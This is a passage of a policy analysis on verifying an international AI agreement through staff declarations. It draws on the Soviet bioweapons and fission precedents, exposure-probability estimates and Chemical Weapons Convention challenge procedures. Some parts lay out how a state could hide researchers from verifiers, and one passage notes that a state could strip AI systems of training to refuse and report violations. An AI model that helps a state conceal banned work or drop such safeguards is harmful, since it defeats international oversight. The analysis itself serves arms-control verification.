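The simplest way to leave people off the list at a declared company is to give them misleading job titles. Tarnwell, the fictional developer, could describe 12 of its 50 infrastructure engineers as maintenance staff. An inspector could find out in a day, from the cluster's records, that they launch training runs. But an honest company might describe the same 12 people that way, so the discovery alone would be weak evidence of deception. It would be more worrying if all 12 worked on one project that the company had also mislabeled.

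Secret employers are harder to deal with, because moving to one is legal and common. An engineer who joins a defense laboratory may stop publishing and close her online profile whether she works on radar or on a banned model. One such move is not evidence of a violation, and a state can cite secrecy to avoid explaining even a cluster of them. The agreement should therefore settle in advance which questions the state must answer. An acceptable minimum might be a headcount for each military laboratory that does AI work, plus a right to meet off-site with a few of the people who have moved there.

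A front company has to look like a business, and a payroll too large for its products often gives it away. Secondment, in which an employer lends someone to another organization, is harder to detect because the first employer keeps paying that person and its payroll still matches the list, but the person's attendance changes. If an employer declares a researcher who has not entered the building or logged in since March, an inspector should ask who manages her work.

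Someone who works abroad also appears in the host country's records. Those records are a strong check if the host belongs to the agreement and wants it to work. If the host is outside the agreement, nobody there has a duty to report her, and the verifier would have to notice that she had left home and never appeared on another list.

People with no public record, such as new graduates or engineers who have spent their whole careers in secret work, would not appear on any outside list. Their universities would still have records of them, and their teachers would remember the good students. A team of unknowns would probably also need a few experienced leaders, whom the verifier is most likely to know of.

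According to Baker and colleagues, the main way a violator could defeat checks that depend on staff is to use a small group of well-vetted, closely watched people. But building such a group creates witnesses. Background investigators talk to former employers, and some people the project approaches will refuse. If 45 engineers hear some version of the offer and 15 join, 30 outsiders know that somebody was recruiting. Scher suggests sting operations, in which the authorities pose as recruiters for a banned project. These would also make real recruiters' work harder, because a cautious engineer could not tell a real offer from a test.

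### The physicists who stopped publishing

Sometimes a sign of secret work is that familiar researchers stop publishing, as Georgy Flyorov noticed with fission. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak, both Soviet physicists, discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without an outside trigger. Two years later, as a lieutenant in the Red Army, Flyorov got hold of recent foreign journals to see what others had published on the subject. According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission in two years.

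Physicists in America had agreed in 1940 to hold back their fission papers so that Germany could not use them. Flyorov inferred from the lack of published papers that both the Germans and the Western Allies were working on a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project. Kurchatov did not reply, and Flyorov then wrote to Stalin.

His inference was good, but he could not tell from missing papers how large either effort was. The American project became enormous, and the German one never came close to a weapon. Stalin also did not rely on Flyorov alone. He started a small program in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by his scientists and by intelligence reports on the Allied project, according to a note in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short account of Flyorov's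 life, adds that the army recalled him from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

A verifier of an AI agreement would find this kind of silence much harder to interpret. If the agreement banned research on better training methods, people who obeyed it would also stop publishing on the subject. The verifier would learn more by finding out where individual authors had gone.

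### A secret program whose staff nobody noticed

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of the new program ran through Biopreparat, an organization that presented itself as a civilian drug maker. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that besides five military laboratories, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, and the ministries of health and agriculture. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that the program employed more than 40,000 people, 9,000 of them scientists.

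Most of the people at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, had ordinary employers and job titles, and some went to conferences abroad, but the state hid the purpose of their work. Legitimate civilian research apparently never exceeded about 15 percent of the activity at any Biopreparat site. A personnel declaration could therefore have listed every scientist at the correct institute and been wrong only about what they did there.

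The secrecy also limited what the staff knew. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the program was classified at a higher level than the nuclear program because the work was about to become illegal under international law. Even Biopreparat managers lacked the clearance to learn how leaders made the main decisions. All the former scientists whom Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed had attended security-service briefings, where they were told that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that their country had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude, but anyone who believed them had no reason to think there was anything to report.

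Western governments had clues about the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, and Western experts never accepted the official explanation of contaminated meat. But American intelligence on the program "left much to be desired," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and revealed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

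Hiding 9,000 scientists would be harder today, when people carry phones and keep online profiles, but the Soviet cover story would be easier to copy. Making vaccines gave Soviet institutes a reason to own fermenters and employ microbiologists. Similarly, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets companies keep running existing models for customers, which gives them a reason to own AI chips and employ people who know how to use them.

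### The odds that someone surfaces

Suppose a state hides 150 people, and each has a 2 percent chance of appearing in a record outside the state's control that connects them to the secret work. The chance that at least one of them appears in such a record is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 percent. If the state chose people carefully enough to cut each one's chance to 0.2 percent, the chance that at least one appears would be 1 − 0.998^150, or about 26 percent.

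| People hidden | At least one surfaces, if each has a 2% chance | At least one surfaces, if each has a 0.2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 26% | 3% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 150 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,500 | Almost certain | 95% |

Nobody has measured either chance, and both figures could be far off. The calculation still shows how careful a state would have to be. To keep the risk of exposure below 5 percent, a state with 150 hidden people would have to hold each person's chance to about 1 in 3,000. One engineer who lists the job on a loan application, or whose old supervisor mentions it in a speech, would be enough to push the risk above 5 percent.

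The formula assumes that the 150 chances are independent, so that one person's exposure doesn't change the chance of another's. In practice one security office would protect them all. Suppose that office is equally likely to be good, giving each person a 0.2 percent chance of surfacing, or poor, giving each a 3.8 percent chance. The average is still 2 percent, but the probability that at least one person surfaces falls from 95 to 63 percent. If a leak would expose either everyone or no one, that probability would be 2 percent. But linked exposures are easier for the verifier to recognize, since ten people who surface together are hard to dismiss as clerical errors.

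Someone also has to notice the name. Even an honest list produces false alarms, and if an analyst working through them recognized only half of the genuine cases, the 95 percent would fall to 78 percent and the 26 percent to 14 percent.

The longer a state hides people, the more likely it is that at least one of them will be exposed. If each person had a 0.2 percent chance of being exposed every year, a project with 150 people would have a 26 percent chance of at least one exposure over one year and a 95 percent chance over ten. The verifier's odds therefore depend heavily on how quickly a secret team could reach its goal.

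### How AI agents change the numbers

A state that needs fewer people can hide them more easily, and AI agents may reduce the number it needs. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. By Anthropic's own figures in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude also wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May.

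OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have an automated "research intern," which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. In an outside test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

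None of these figures measures how many people a project needs. A company whose agents lead a quarter of the research may use them to do more research with the same staff, and AI companies were still hiring quickly when these figures came out. A secret project with a fixed goal would have more reason to use agents to keep its staff small, because each extra person adds to the risk of exposure.

Scher argues that once AI systems are good enough at AI research, a project will need computing power but no human experts. Baker and colleagues also say that automation could make verification through personnel less effective. In the calculation above, replacing 135 of 150 researchers with AI agents cuts the chance of exposure from 95 to 26 percent. A tenfold improvement in secrecy would have the same effect, and a state that did both would face a 3 percent chance of exposure.

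The main reply is that a project would still need the leaders, overseers and data-center staff whom Baker and colleagues expect to remain. Hiding a data center also takes more people than running one openly. For example, a state could try to hide its chips from satellites by putting them underwater, but it might have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and their employees would then know about the site. A project with 15 researchers and 135 builders and technicians again has 150 people who could reveal something about it.

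This reply is convincing for large data centers but weak for small ones, because sixteen chips in a back room need no construction crew. Most technicians would also not be covered persons, so leaving them off the list would not be a violation.

An agreement could try to ensure that AI research still needs people. Scher suggests allowing monitored chips to run only approved models, so that a secret team could not use them for automated research. Another option is to limit computer code to perhaps 5 percent of a new model's training data and test that the finished model is poor at AI research. He warns that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. The limits also would not stop a state from using existing models if it had copies and some undeclared chips.

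Baker and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove that training, but the person who removed it could reveal this.

### What should happen after a mismatch

When a verifier finds someone who seems to be missing from a list, it needs a procedure that gives an honest state a fair chance to explain without giving a dishonest one much time to prepare. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model. The table pairs its steps with a version for staff lists.

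| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Version for a staff list |
|---|---|---|
| Query | A state asks another directly, or through the Executive Council, which forwards the request within 24 hours | The verifier asks the national authority about a missing person or group |
| Deadline | 10 days, with an explanation of how the answer settles the doubt | 10 days, with the person's employer and role and a way to meet them |
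| Correction | No set form | The state adds the entry, with the date and the reason for the error |
| Further inquiry | The Council can have experts examine the data and write a factual report | Inspectors interview the person and their teammates and read access records |
| Escalation | After 60 days, a state may request a special session of all members | The same |
| Inspection | A state may request one at any stage, and the inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice | A visit to the place where the person works |

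Few mismatches should go through all the formal steps. If an honest list of 5,000 people produced 150 false alarms a year and all of them went to the governing council, it would receive about three a week and soon stop reading them. The verifier's staff and the national authority could settle most of them by correcting the entry. The formal steps would be for cases that the authority could not explain, or for people whose work was important enough that a mistake would be serious.

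A state can reply by a deadline without giving useful answers. In October 2021, 45 countries used the convention to put questions to Russia about the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to a statement on the website of the OPCW (2021), the convention's inspectorate. Meier and Kelle (2021) point out that this was the least confrontational route available, and that Russia itself had suggested the same procedure in 2018 after a poisoning in Britain. Russia then put its own questions to France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The four countries replied on October 18, within the time limit, but the Russian Federation (2021) dismissed their answers as "bereft of substance." The United Kingdom (2021) complained that Russia's own reply had not attempted to answer any of the four questions put to it.

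A query about staff is easier to settle than that dispute because the verifier can check the answer. It can ask where Jonas Reuter works, and an inspector can go there and meet him. The agreement should say that a reply counts only if it names an employer and offers a meeting. A state could still present a man with a convincing cover story, but it would have only ten days to prepare him and his colleagues.

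Ten days is too long if the verifier suspects that Reuter is at a secret laboratory. A query would warn the state, which could then move him and the machines. Under the convention, states should try clarification first "whenever possible," but they do not have to wait, and an inspection team can arrive 12 hours after the state hears of the request. Verifiers of an AI agreement should have the same choice. They could send queries when the likely explanation is bad paperwork, and go straight to an inspection when they have a location.

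The convention also makes inspections hard to block. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision. By contrast, the consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. If their two-member council used the chemical weapons rule instead, neither state could vote when one requested an inspection of the other, so the inspection would go ahead.

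Countries may not use even a strong right to inspect. Scher notes that no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, and governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The convention also discourages abuse by letting the council consider whether the accuser should help pay for an unfounded inspection. Innocent omissions are common in staff lists, so countries would probably make more use of a milder first step, such as an interview on neutral ground.

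States could also rehearse these queries. The treaty banning nuclear test explosions has a similar clarification step, but it has received far less attention than the treaty's monitoring stations and practice inspections, according to Open Nuclear Network (2024). Parties to an AI agreement could practice with a query about a fictional engineer left off a state's list, and check that their contact details work before the first real query.

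### Whistleblowers and intelligence

All of these steps start from a name or a place. The list will give neither for a covert project, so the verifier would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence, which Scher ranks first. He models rewards for informants on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement would need a separate fund for rewards, because a government running a secret laboratory would not be paying fines.

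Whistleblowers have to know that something is wrong. Pasechnik said he was unaware for a long time that his work violated the treaty, and that he repeatedly tried to move some of it to civilian purposes before he defected, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). A verifier could send the rules to everyone on a declaration, but people left off it would not receive them, so the rules would have to be public and well known. Scher suggests that national leaders declare secret AI work a serious offense even when a superior orders it. He cites as precedent a 1973 directive in which the head of the CIA ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

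Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their employer has told the verifier, in confidence, and meet the verifier's staff regularly in person. For a staff list, this would mean showing each team its own entries. A researcher at Tarnwell would quickly notice if the colleague at the next desk was missing from the list.

Even large programs can go many years without a defector. Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years when Pasechnik left. If it employed 5,000 scientists on average, that is one senior defection in 75,000 scientist-years. At that rate, a team of 150 would produce one every 500 years. This is a single case from a closed country that controlled foreign travel, and the average is a guess, so the rate for an AI project could be far higher. But the case is still a reason not to count on someone coming forward.

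National intelligence agencies don't need the cooperation of the state they are watching. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies, but they oppose letting an international body spy, because that would expose states to new risks. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. That would fail if the two agreed to overlook each other's projects, or if one kept quiet about a violation to protect a source.

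A staff list could make intelligence easier to use. Suppose an American agency learns from an informant that Reuter works at an undeclared site in another country. The agency may be unwilling to publish its evidence, but it can ask why Reuter is missing from the list without explaining how it knows about him. The question could still endanger the informant if only a handful of people knew where Reuter worked. In that case, the agency would do better to wait for a second source, such as a visa file or an old paper, that gives it another reason to ask.

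Some omissions come to light only after a government falls. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and submitted declarations that inspectors never considered complete. Rebels overthrew its president in December 2024. Since March 2025, the OPCW has visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former chemical weapons experts and collected over 6,000 documents, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). A secret AI project might finish its work in a year or two, long before a similar investigation could begin.
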